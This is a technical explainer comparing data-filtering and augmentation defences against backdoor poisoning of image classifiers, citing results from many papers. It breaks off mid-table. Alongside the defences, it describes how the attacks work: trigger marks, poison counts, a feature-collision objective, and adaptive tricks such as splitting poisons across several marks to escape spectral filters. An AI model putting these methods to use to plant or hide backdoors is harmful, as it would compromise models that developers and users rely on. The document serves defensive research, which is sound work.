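# Fair comparison of filtering and augmentation defences against backdoor data poisoning

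## What is backdoor data poisoning, and why is it hard to compare defences against it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Developers usually get some of this data by scraping it from the web, buying it or pooling it with partners, and anyone who can slip examples into it gains some influence over the finished model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses that influence to teach the model a hidden rule. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker has chosen (the target label) whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) appears.

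Filtering defences try to find the poisoned examples and delete them before the final training run. Augmentation defences keep the suspect examples and change or add to the training data so that the model does not learn the trigger. It is hard to tell which approach works better, and understanding why requires some knowledge of the attack.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard illustration in *BadNets*. They copied some images from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, added one bright pixel to the bottom right corner of each copy, and put the copies in the training data with a wrong label. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In the worst case, the trained network missed the attacker's label on 0.09% of the marked images, while its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also photographed a real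 stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it. A traffic-sign network poisoned in the same way classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who outsources the whole training job, so their attacker could also adjust the training settings, and in some runs did. In the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considered a weaker attacker, who can only add training examples and has no access to the training system. About 50 poisoned examples in a training set of some 600,000 were enough to plant a pattern trigger. The weaker attacker is the relevant one here, because a defender who filters or augments data must at least control the training.

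### One attack from start to finish

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) gives enough numbers to follow a single attack from start to finish. It uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and cat. There are 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify airplanes as birds.

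The attacker takes 500 pictures of airplanes and puts the same small mark in the same place on each. Tran and colleagues used a single pixel, an X or an L. One of their examples is a grey pixel near the bottom right of an airplane, which could pass for a bit of cloud. The attacker labels the marked pictures "bird" and adds them to the training set. The defender, unaware of this, trains an ordinary image classifier on the resulting 50,500 images.

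Training adjusts the network to reduce its errors on the labels it has. The network can fit the 5,000 genuine birds by learning what birds look like, but this doesn't work for the 500 marked airplanes, because nearly everything in those pictures indicates an airplane. The mark is the one thing they share that other airplanes lack, so relying on it is an easy way to get their labels right. Tran and colleagues argue that the network's internal features will tend to amplify the mark's signal because the mark alone strongly indicates the label. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in their own networks. Their digit classifier had first-layer filters that appeared to detect only the trigger, and their traffic-sign classifier had groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.

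Tran and colleagues tested the backdoor by putting the mark on 1,000 airplane pictures from outside the training set. The network classified 89.8% of them as birds. That figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. A network trained on clean data classified 1.2% of the same marked airplanes as birds, presumably because some airplanes look like birds at this resolution. This rate is the floor for the ASR. For another pair of classes in the same experiments the floor was 8%, so a defence that lowered the ASR to 8.2% there had removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect.

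The poisoned network's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on test images without the mark, was 92.32%, compared with 92.67% for a network trained on clean data. The difference is 35 images in 10,000, and some of the other poisoned networks scored higher than the clean one. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

(There is a third measure, robust accuracy: the share of triggered inputs that still receive their true label. It is not simply the remainder after ASR, because a marked airplane that escapes the "bird" label may end up as a ship.)

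Small changes to the attack can change the ASR considerably. Reducing the number of marked airplanes from 500 to 250 lowered the ASR to 74.2%, but 250 poisons with a different mark and pair of classes gave an ASR of 99.8%.

### Poison rates and labels

The poison rate is the share of a dataset that is poisoned, so it means little unless the denominator is stated. Tran and colleagues list the attack above as 10%, because 500 is a tenth of the 5,000 genuine birds. The same 500 images are just under 1% of the whole pool of 50,500. If five parties, including the attacker, had each supplied a fifth of the pool, those images would be about 5% of the attacker's contribution.

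All three figures describe the same attack. Readers can confuse such rates because researchers calculate them differently. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, calculates the rate over the entire dataset. Its 10% on CIFAR-10 means 5,000 poisoned images, ten times as many as Tran and colleagues' 10%.

The airplane attack is a dirty-label attack because the attacker changes the labels. A person looking through the images labelled "bird" would find 500 airplanes among them. In a clean-label attack, the attacker marks pictures of actual birds and leaves their correct labels in place, hoping that the network will still connect the mark with "bird". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, regards clean-label attacks as the more realistic threat in many settings, because attackers often don't control the labels. For instance, someone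 who wants to poison a malware detector can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or some other outside process labels them.

Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples, according to NIST. That makes sense, because a marked bird already looks like a bird, so the network can label it correctly without the mark. An attacker who can only alter existing pictures also has just 5,000 birds to work with in CIFAR-10, or 10% of the original pool. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review and re-test of backdoor defences, ran into this limit on CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 smaller classes, where poisoning an entire class affects only 1% of the pool. A comparison of defences on CIFAR-100 with 5% of the pool poisoned therefore excludes clean-label attacks of this kind.

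### Targeted poisoning is a different attack

Comparisons of backdoor attacks often include a closely related attack called targeted poisoning, in which the attacker tries to get one particular test input, or a handful, misclassified. Targeted poisoning uses no trigger and changes only the training data, whereas a backdoor attack also changes the test data. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) use this difference to distinguish the two attacks in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*.

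One common method, feature collision, shows how far apart the two can be. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe it as follows. The attacker chooses a test image x_t, say one specific photograph of an airplane, and a correctly labelled training image x_b of a bird. Using a pre-trained network f that turns images into feature vectors, the attacker then searches for a poisoned image x that minimises

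‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖².

The first term moves the poison towards the airplane in the network's feature space. The second keeps it looking like the original bird, so that its label still seems right, and β sets the balance between the two terms. With enough such poisons near the airplane in feature space, the trained model is likely to classify that whole region as "bird", including the chosen airplane. Other airplanes should be unaffected.

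Success rates measure different things for backdoor attacks and targeted poisoning. Researchers can calculate a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) by testing a single network on 1,000 marked pictures. Targeted poisoning aims at one chosen picture, so each network gives only a yes or a no, and researchers have to repeat the attack with many chosen pictures to get a percentage. An 80% success rate therefore means that 80% of marked pictures fooled one network in the first case, and that 80% of the repeated attacks worked in the second. The defences also face different tasks, because a method that teaches a network to ignore small marks has no mark to work on in targeted poisoning.

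The term "targeted" can be confusing because papers about trigger-based attacks also use it. Gu and colleagues call a backdoor attack "targeted" if the attacker specifies the output label, and Chen and colleagues use the word in their title. Below, "targeted poisoning" always means the attack without a trigger.

### What the defender has to work with

Cinà and colleagues list four things that a defender may have: the (possibly poisoned) training data, a separate set of clean data, control of the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. Someone who downloads a finished model may have only its parameters, and so has no data to filter or augment. The defender in the airplane example has the pool of 50,500 images and controls the training procedure.

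Trusted data, meaning examples the defender knows are free of poison, can make a large difference. Wu and colleagues give several of the defences in their benchmark a clean subset equal to 5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 that is 2,500 images, five times the number of poisons in the airplane attack. The filter that Tran and colleagues propose needs no trusted images, but it does need an upper bound on the number of poisoned ones, which a real defender might also lack.

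A defender may also know who contributed which data. Goldblum and colleagues discuss federated learning, in which many users train on their own devices and send updates to a central server. Each user fully controls a small part of the data and has no control over the rest. If a pool records the source of each image, a defender who finds one bad image has reason to suspect the others from that source. The defender may also be a contributor. The defender share, V_d, is the fraction of the pool that the defender supplies. If the defender supplies 10,100 of the 50,500 images, V_d is 0.2. These images can serve as trusted data if the defender collected them carefully.

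Published comparisons do not always hold these things equal. Abad and colleagues tested defences with different assumptions, and they state that their experiments follow no single threat model. This is reasonable for a broad survey, but part of any gap between two methods may reflect what each was given.

### Where filtering and augmentation fit

Wu and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Before training, a defender can look for poisoned examples and remove them. During training, the defender can change the procedure so that the model does not learn the backdoor. After training, the defender can repair the model, for example by removing suspicious neurons or by training it a little further on trusted data. When the model is in use, the defender can screen inputs for triggers.

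Filtering and augmentation both belong to the early part of this sequence, when there is still a chance of preventing the backdoor altogether. Abad and colleagues include "sanitizing or augmenting" the data in their definition of defences that act before training. In practice the boundary is blurry. Many filters first train a network on the poisoned pool to examine how it represents each image, then delete images and train again. Perhaps for this reason, Abad and colleagues list the filter of Tran and colleagues under "in-training". Wu and colleagues place a similar filter, activation clustering, before training in their text but after training in their summary table. Augmentation can also fall into either stage, because a defender can add examples once before training or alter each batch of images during it. The name of the stage is therefore a poor guide to the resources a method uses or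 the conditions it requires.

### Why a raw difference in attack success is hard to read

Wu and colleagues blame the field's diverse settings for "unfair comparisons or unreliable conclusions", and Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that the attacks themselves are highly sensitive to changes in the test set-up. Comparing a filter with an augmentation scheme is harder still, because the two change different things. On the airplane attack, the filter of Tran and colleagues left 7 of the 500 poisons in place, and the retrained network classified 1.5% of marked airplanes as birds. Suppose that the figure for an augmentation scheme on the same attack was 4%. The filter's algorithm, as written, discards the 750 most suspicious images from every class, 7,500 in all, so the final network trains on 43,000 images, and the defence requires two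 training runs. A scheme that added 5,000 images would train on 55,500. If both networks make the same number of passes through their data, the augmented one takes about 29% more training steps; if both take the same number of steps, it trains on each image less often. The gap of 2.5 points might therefore come from the poisons that the filter caught, the roughly 7,000 clean images that it also discarded, the added examples, or the length of training, and the two success rates alone are not enough to determine which.

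## How do defences that filter suspect training data work?

The filter of Tran and colleagues scores every image, ranks the images in each class by score, and removes a set number from the top of each ranking. In the airplane attack, it caught nearly all the poisons but also discarded thousands of clean images. This method can fail if the scores do not distinguish poisons from clean images or if the number to remove is wrong.

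### Spectral signatures

Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, uses the internal features of a trained network to separate the marked airplanes from the real birds. These features amplify the mark, so they work much better than pixels, which don't separate the two groups because ordinary pictures differ from one another far more than a small mark changes any of them.

1. Train a network on the whole pool, poisons included.
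2. Run every image labelled "bird" through the network and record the output of a late layer. This turns each image x_i into a vector R(x_i), its learned representation.
3. Compute the mean R̂ of these vectors and subtract it from each one.
4. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the vectors vary most.
5. Give each image the score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
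6. Remove the images with the highest scores. If ε is an upper bound on the number of poisons, remove 1.5ε images.
7. Do the same for every other class, since the attacker's target is unknown, and train a new network from scratch on what is left.

(The square is there because a singular vector has no preferred sign, so the poisons can lie at either end of the line.)

It is not obvious that the poisons should lie along the direction of greatest variance. Let p be the poisoned fraction of the class, and Δ the difference between the average representation of the poisons and that of the clean images. The covariance of the mixed class is then

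Σ = (1 − p)Σ_clean + pΣ_poison + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term is extra variance along Δ, which exists only because the class contains two groups. If this term is large enough, v points roughly along Δ and the poisons get high scores. Tran and colleagues recorded this effect in an airplane-to-bird attack, where adding the poisons raised the largest singular value of the bird class from 1,194 to 1,613, but the next largest only from 1,116 to 1,207.

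They also prove a sufficient condition. If σ² is a bound on the variance of each group in any direction, the scores separate the two groups, apart from a small fraction of each, whenever

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/p.

With 500 poisons added to 5,000 birds, p is 1/11, so the averages must be about 8σ apart. With 50 poisons, p is 1/101 and the distance rises to nearly 25σ. The paper acknowledges that the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the dependence on p matters in practice because the averages must be further apart when poisons are rarer.

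Variety among the clean images also hinders the method, because it raises σ². To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and poisoned it with marked automobiles. The filter still removed every poison. The defence can also work when some poisons remain. On the airplane attack with 250 poisons, the filter left 57 in place, yet the retrained network classified only 2.0% of marked airplanes as birds, compared with a floor of 1.2%.

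### When the assumed number of poisons is wrong

The removal rule depends on the defender's guess at how many poisons there are. Suppose a defender of CIFAR-10 expects at most 500 poisons and so removes 750 images from each class. Suppose also that the ranking places every poison above every clean image. The target class has 5,000 clean images plus however many poisons the attacker added.

| True number of poisons | Poisons removed | Poisons missed | Clean images lost from the target class | Clean images lost from all ten classes |
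|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 700 | 7,450 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 250 | 7,000 |
| 1,500 | 750 | 750 | 0 | 6,750 |

With 1,500 poisons, the filter leaves 750 behind even though it makes no ranking mistakes. The backdoor would probably survive, since 500 poisons were enough to plant the airplane backdoor. With 50 poisons, the filter removes 14% of the target class's clean images to stop an attack that may have been too small to work. The total loss of clean images is nearly the same in all three cases, and most of it comes from the nine classes that the attacker didn't poison.

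Real rankings are worse than this, especially when poisons are few. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, varied the number of poisons in a single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. With 125 poisons and no defence, the ASR was 63%. Between roughly 64 and 256 poisons, the spectral filter removed clean images instead of poisoned ones, and the attack then succeeded more often than with no defence at all. The arithmetic gives one possible reason. If all 750 removed images are clean and all 50 poisons stay, the poisoned share of the class rises from 0.99% to 1.16%. (Tran and colleagues had good results with 250 poisons, so the point of failure evidently depends on the attack and the network.)

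Researchers also apply the rule differently, so two papers can report results for "spectral signatures" after discarding quite different amounts of data. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) removed 20% of each class when testing spectral signatures against 250 or 500 poisons, and 30% against 1,000. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) set the cut-off at the 85th percentile of the scores, which removes 15%. The difference between 15% and 20% is 250 images in a class of 5,000, or 2,500 across CIFAR-10. The number of poisons is even harder to guess when there are several attackers, because each one adds more.

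Researchers still use the method as a starting point. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that process program code. Every attack configuration in the paper reached an ASR of 100%, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. By the condition above, such a low rate makes the poisons harder to find but evidently doesn't weaken the attack.

### Activation clustering

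Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also begin by training a network on the poisoned pool. (This is a different team from Chen, Liu and colleagues, who studied the weaker attacker.) They then split the images in a class into two groups and check whether one group is poisoned, instead of ranking the images.

For each training example, the defender records the activations of the last hidden layer as a long vector. Distances between vectors this long are not very informative, so the defender compresses them first. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis to reduce each vector to ten statistically independent components. The defender then splits each class in two with k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats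 both steps until the assignments stop changing.

K-means always produces two clusters, whether or not there is any poison. Chen and colleagues offer three tests for deciding what the clusters mean.

The most reliable method in their experiments was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the images in that cluster. The cluster's score is l/p, where l is the number of images the network assigns to the label they carry and p is the number it assigns to the most common other class. A cluster counts as poisoned if its score is below a threshold, by default 1. In a test on handwritten digits, the new network assigned 1% of a poisoned cluster to its stated label, "0", and 90% to the class the attacker had taken the images from, which gave a score of 0.01. An unpoisoned cluster from the same class scored 15.

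A test that needs less computation compares the sizes of the clusters. When 15% of a digit class was poisoned, the class split 85/15. Most clean classes split roughly in half, though the most uneven split 70/30. This test needs an upper limit on the poisoned share of a class, similar to the one in spectral signatures.

The last test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less. Most of the ten poisoned classes scored higher, but two scored 0.10 and 0.09, so no threshold separates all the poisoned classes from the clean ones. Chen and colleagues note that a defender with trusted data could use that data to choose a better threshold.

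Finally, the defender removes the poisoned cluster and retrains. A shortcut is to relabel the poisoned examples with their original class and continue training the existing network. On the digits, this took 14 passes over the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes over the full dataset for training from scratch.

The choice of test affects how much clean data activation clustering removes. Jin and colleagues describe the method as discarding the smaller cluster. Applied to every class, that version would remove 1,500 images from a clean class of 5,000 that split 70/30, and up to 2,500 from one that split evenly. The version with the reclassification test would remove nothing from either class if the test correctly identified both as clean, but it requires an extra training run.

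Clustering also depends on the poisons forming a group of their own. Chen and colleagues got nearly perfect separation on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, but they poisoned at least 10% of the target class. Clustering still worked when they merged several digits into one class or drew poisons from several classes. However, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), feature clustering separates poisoned and clean images poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

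### SPECTRE: making a faint signal stronger

Hayase and colleagues explain why the plain spectral filter misses small groups of poisons. Clean images vary much more in some directions of the representation than in others. If the poisons differ from the clean images in a direction with little natural variation, the top singular vector follows a direction with more natural variation, and the filter removes unusual clean images instead of the poisons.

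Their filter, SPECTRE, corrects for this by rescaling the representations so that the clean images vary equally in all directions, a step called whitening. Any direction that still has unusually high variance is then probably due to the poisons. Whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean images alone, which the defender cannot compute directly because the poisons are mixed in. SPECTRE instead estimates them with methods from robust statistics, whose results a small fraction of poisons cannot shift very far.

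These estimators need a lot of data, but each class has only 5,000 images and the representations have 4,096 dimensions. The defender therefore first projects the representations onto k leading directions. If k is too small, the projection may lose the direction that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones, and if k is too large, the estimates become unreliable. Even a seemingly moderate k of 60 can fail completely, so SPECTRE includes a procedure for choosing k.

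After whitening, SPECTRE scores each vector using a method intermediate between squared length, which weights all directions equally, and squared projection on the top direction, which ignores all others. A parameter α sets how much weight the top directions get. In one test with 250 poisoned examples, filtering by squared length left 69 of them in place, filtering by the top direction alone left 97, and filtering by the intermediate score with α = 4 left 30.

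As before, the defender then removes the 1.5ε highest-scoring images, but only from the class that SPECTRE identifies as the likely target. With 500 poisons and a perfect ranking, this would remove 250 clean images instead of 7,000. If SPECTRE identified the wrong class, it would remove none of the poisons. Hayase and colleagues report that the results are not sensitive to the factor of 1.5, but the method needs an estimate of the poisoned fraction. The guarantee behind its estimators also holds only when the clean data follow a Gaussian distribution.

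### Filters that use the training process itself

Jin and colleagues filter data without using representations. They assume that training on marked airplanes labelled "bird" should not help a network recognise real birds, and that training on real birds should not help it fit the marked airplanes.

Let S and T be two sets of examples. Let e(S | T) be the error on S of a network trained on a random fraction of S and T combined, averaged over many random draws, and let e(S) be the same quantity when T is empty. T is incompatible with S if e(S) ≤ e(S | T), meaning that adding T does not reduce the error on S. Jin and colleagues prove that if every subset of the clean data and every subset of the poisoned data are incompatible with each other in both directions, then the smallest subset with the lowest possible error e is either all clean or all poisoned. A defender could therefore repeatedly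 find and remove such subsets, dividing the dataset into parts that are each all clean or all poisoned.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the algorithm approximates the search. It trains briefly on a sample of the current subset, calculates the loss on every image, keeps the images with the lowest loss, and repeats with a smaller subset. On CIFAR-10, each round produces a piece containing about 12% of the data, and eight rounds use up the dataset. Running the whole process three times gives 24 pieces. The defender then trains a network on each piece and has the networks vote on the label of every image. Since most pieces should be clean, images whose labels lose the vote are suspect.

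This filter works without an estimate of the number of poisons, provided they make up less than half of the data. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, it discarded between about 3,550 and 4,020 clean images, roughly half as many as spectral signatures discards in the worked example. However, it requires more computation than training the final network. It trains 24 networks for 40 passes each over an eighth of the data, which is equivalent to about 120 passes over the full dataset, compared with 100 for the final network.

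The method is also tied to one training procedure. Jin and colleagues filtered data from a clean-label attack using their own settings, then trained the final network with the attack's original settings. The attack success rate was 14.1%, down from 49.1% without a defence but still well above the 2.4% for a network trained only on clean data. A comparison that filters under one set of settings and trains under another may therefore understate how well the method can work.

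Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, turn the problem around and look for a small subset that is certainly clean. A network trained only on clean data should have a high loss on poisons, because their labels or features look wrong to it. So Meta-Sift looks for a subset B on which to train such that the network does as badly as possible on everything else:

maximise Σ L(θ(B), z) over all examples z outside B,

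where θ(B) is the network trained on B and L is the loss. B must contain the same number of examples from each class and at least half of the data. That constraint reflects the assumption that poisons are a minority.

An exact search is again infeasible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during two passes through the data. It repeats this several times, applying random crops, rotations and blurring to the images, and averages each image's weights. The images with the highest average weights in each class form the clean subset.

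Zeng and colleagues could reliably extract about 5% of a dataset in this way, which they say is too little to train a good model on. Meta-Sift is therefore only part of a defence, supplying trusted data to other methods. The purity of that data matters a great deal. For one detector that relies on 100 trusted images, replacing a single image with a poison reduced the share of poisons it caught from 99.95% to 3.11%.

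Checking images by hand is an unreliable substitute. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from data-labelling companies to inspect poisoned sets of CIFAR-10 images. The inspectors missed about 11% of the poisons when the attacker had changed both the image and the label, and more than 86% when only the image had changed. Selecting the images with the lowest spectral scores was also unreliable. On one clean-label attack, the selected subset contained two-thirds more poisons than a random selection would have.

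### What happens when the assumptions fail

The five methods make different demands on the defender:

| Method | How poisons must differ from clean data | What the defender must know about their number | Trusted data | Training before the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Far from the class average along the direction of greatest variance | An upper bound | None | One network |
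| Activation clustering | A separate cluster in the last hidden layer | An upper bound, for the size test; under half of a class, for the silhouette test | Optional, to set a threshold | One network, plus another for the reclassification test |
| SPECTRE | High variance in some direction after whitening | An estimate of the poisoned fraction | None | One network |
| Incompatibility clustering | No benefit to clean data from training on poisons, or the reverse | Under half of the data | None | Many networks on subsets |
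| Meta-Sift | High loss under a network trained on clean data | Under half of each class | None; it produces some | Several networks, two passes each |

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a filter can only distinguish a backdoor from natural patterns in the data if its designer assumes in advance how the two differ. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then pushed the trained network towards "cat". Cats in hats are unusual, but their labels are correct and nothing in the data marks them as an attack. Triggers can also arise without an attacker. A network trained on the unmodified ImageNet can label a picture "tennis ball" just because a tennis ball has been added to it.

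An adaptive attacker knows what the defender has assumed and can try to make the assumption false. To evade the spectral filter, the attacker can divide the poisons into groups with different marks, so that no single direction carries the whole signal. Hayase and colleagues found that with two marks, most of the poisons escaped. Other attacks keep the poisons close to clean images in the representation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* reports a test of the spectral filter against one such attack. The filter was given the poisoned class, which contained 100 poisons, and flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisons.

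The evidence on incompatibility clustering is more mixed. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that an attacker can design clean-label poisons that do help with clean data, which would hide them from this filter. Yet Jin and colleagues reduced the success of their clean-label attacks to below 1% in 41 of 45 cases. They also tested an attacker who runs the clustering in advance and spreads the poisons across the pieces. The defence still kept the attack's success below 1% in 20 of 24 cases, compared with 22 for the ordinary attack. It did worse against large attacks on every class at once. With 20% of each class poisoned, the filter missed about 9,000 of 10,000 poisons in two of the four versions tested.

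Zeng and colleagues tested their defence, Meta-Sift, against poisoned images modified to earn higher weights, and none were among the 1,000 images it selected. They leave open whether a practical attack exists. Designers testing their own defence may miss an attack that an outsider would find, so these adaptive results are weaker evidence than they seem.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, which is harder for an attacker to evade. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the network's output on images that have it. A trigger that works with few poisons must be strong, so weakening it to escape detection also weakens the attack. Estimating strength requires training on many random subsets of the data. To illustrate the definition on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 networks, although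 the filter itself uses an approximation that needs less compute. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the filter will remove the clean images that have that feature and leave the poisons in the training set.

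## How do defences that augment training work?

In the airplane attack, the network learned the attacker's mark because almost every picture with it carried the label "bird". Most augmentation defences leave those pictures in the training set and try to make the mark a less reliable predictor of the label. The defender can do this by mixing pictures or by putting other marks on correctly labelled pictures. Alternatively, the defender can let the network learn the attacker's backdoor but plant a second one to override it.

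### Mixing images

Developers already use mixup and CutMix to improve accuracy. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested them as defences against poisoning.

Mixup blends k training images, and blends their labels in the same proportions:

x̂ = λ₁x₁ + … + λₖxₖ,  ŷ = λ₁y₁ + … + λₖyₖ,

where the weights λ are random and add up to 1. Each label y is a list with a 1 for the image's class and a 0 for every other class, so a blended label can be 75% bird and 25% truck.

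CutMix pastes part of one image onto another:

1. Pick two training images, x_i and x_j, and a random number λ between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a box centred on a random point, with sides √(1 − λ) times those of the image, so that its area is a fraction 1 − λ of the whole.
3. Replace the part of x_i inside the box with the same part of x_j.
4. Give the result the label λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j.

Suppose that one image is a marked airplane labelled "bird", the other is a clean truck, and λ is 0.75. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide and high, so the CutMix box measures 16 by 16. Several outcomes are possible:

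| How the images combine | What remains of the mark | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, three parts airplane to one part truck | All of it, at 75% strength | 75% bird, 25% truck |
| CutMix, truck box misses the mark | All of it | 75% bird, 25% truck |
| CutMix, truck box covers the mark | None of it | 75% bird, 25% truck |
| CutMix, airplane box containing the mark lands on the truck | All of it | 25% bird, 75% truck |

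With mixup, the mark and the "bird" label fade together, so the network can still learn that a stronger mark means more "bird". CutMix breaks this link because the mark can appear at full strength on an image labelled mostly "truck" or be missing from one labelled mostly "bird". The edge of the box can also cut the mark in two. Borgnia and colleagues give much the same explanation for why CutMix worked better in their tests.

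They put a 4-by-4 patch on CIFAR-10 images of the target class and kept the correct labels. When they patched 10% of the class, or 1% of the whole training set, the attack succeeded 57% of the time without a defence, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix, averaged over only four runs. In *DP-InstaHide*, an extended version of the same work, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) averaged 20 runs and got 45.6%, 23.9% and 7.0% respectively. When they patched the entire class, mixup had no effect, but CutMix reduced the success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%. CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 94.2%, probably because the undefended network had learned to recognise the patch instead of the class.

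The position of the trigger probably matters too. Averaged over all values of λ, a CutMix box covers a pixel at the centre of the image half the time, but a pixel in the corner only one time in eight. In the 20-run experiments, the patch was in a random place on each image. Many triggers are always in a corner, and these might survive more often.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists mixup and CutMix among the methods that dilute triggers, but describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label or stealthy attacks. CutMix did better than this in *DP-InstaHide*, where it lowered the success rate of one established clean-label attack from 65% to 15%, and of a hidden-trigger attack from 60% to 10%.

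Mixup did better than CutMix against a targeted poisoning attack tested by Borgnia and colleagues, which makes small changes across whole training images and so leaves no mark to cut away. The attack succeeded in 90% of runs without a defence, 75% with CutMix and 45% with mixup. Mixing four images at a time reduced this to 5%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.5%. When an adaptive attacker prepared the poisons on a network trained with the same augmentation, the success rate against four-image mixing rose to 55%. CutMix did slightly better than ordinary mixup against this attacker (60% compared with 72%), perhaps because the attacker cannot predict which part of an image CutMix will replace.

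### What the DP-InstaHide guarantee covers

DP-InstaHide adds random noise to mixup and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Its name comes from InstaHide, an earlier scheme for hiding private images by mixing them, which other researchers broke. Each training image in the new version is

z = (x₁ + … + xₖ)/k + η,

where η is noise from a Laplace distribution with scale σ.

The guarantee uses differential privacy, a limit on how much any single example can affect the result of a random procedure. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes U,

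P[M(D) ∈ U] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ U] + δ.

A small ε means that one example makes little difference. Borgnia and colleagues prove that a training set of T mixed, noisy images satisfies this with δ = 0 and ε ≤ T/(kσ). Mixing four images lowers this bound as much as quadrupling the noise does, because each original contributes only a quarter of the mixture.

An earlier theorem connects this to poisoning. It implies that an attacker with l poisoned examples cannot reduce the attack's probability of failure below e^(−lε) times its value on clean data. The protection therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of poisoned examples grows.

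The full formula behind the bound gives an ε of about 1.14 for 50,000 images, four-way mixing and σ = 1. If an attack would almost always fail on clean data, adding a single poison would leave it at least a 32% chance of failing. With ten poisons, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.001%, and with the 500 in the airplane attack it is practically zero. Even this example assumes an impractical amount of noise. The theorem uses units in which two images differ by at most 1, summed over all pixels, so noise with σ = 1 on every pixel would make the image unrecognisable. The experiments used noise with a scale between 2/255 and 32/255 for each pixel.

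The guarantee is therefore too weak to explain protection against an ordinary backdoor. Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy describes the worst case and that defences usually do better in practice. They also found that the theory predicted well which combinations of mixing and noise worked best, although they tested this on targeted poisoning rather than backdoors.

The theorem covers only equal-weight mixup with Laplace noise. Without noise, ε has no finite bound, so plain mixup has no guarantee, and neither does CutMix. But adding noise helped CutMix in the experiments. It also helped MaxUp, which makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

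### Training on the defender's own triggers

If the defender of the airplane dataset somehow knew the attacker's mark, they could add it to 5,000 clean pictures, 500 from each class, and keep the correct labels. Of the 5,500 marked pictures then in the training set, 1,000, or 18%, would be labelled "bird", so the mark would be almost useless for predicting the label.

A real defender doesn't know the attacker's mark, so they train the network to ignore many other marks, hoping it will ignore the attacker's as well. Methods differ in how they produce the marks and which pictures they add them to.

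Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapt adversarial training, a technique that hardens networks by training them on inputs designed to fool them. Their version simulates a poisoning attack in every batch of training images:

1. Split the batch at random into pretend poisons and pretend targets. In the main experiments, each image had a 75% chance of becoming a poison.
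2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
3. Run a poisoning attack on the pretend poisons, altering them so that the current network is more likely to give the targets the wrong label.
4. Train on the whole batch, altered images included, with all the original labels.

The method needs no trusted data, but the defender must decide in advance how much an attacker could change an image. Greater protection also lowers accuracy and lengthens training. In one test against targeted poisoning, raising the share of pretend poisons from 25% to 75% lowered the attack's success rate from 90% to 10%, and clean accuracy from 91.2% to 88.6%. Training took 40 minutes, compared with 8 without the defence.

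For a backdoor with a patch trigger, the simulated attack puts a patch on both the pretend poisons and the pretend targets. Geiping and colleagues tried different sources for this patch against a real attacker who had put a 4-by-4 trigger, either a noisy checkerboard or a tiny Firefox logo, on 5% of the training data.

| Patch used by the defender | ASR, checkerboard | ASR, logo | Training time |
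|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 17 minutes |
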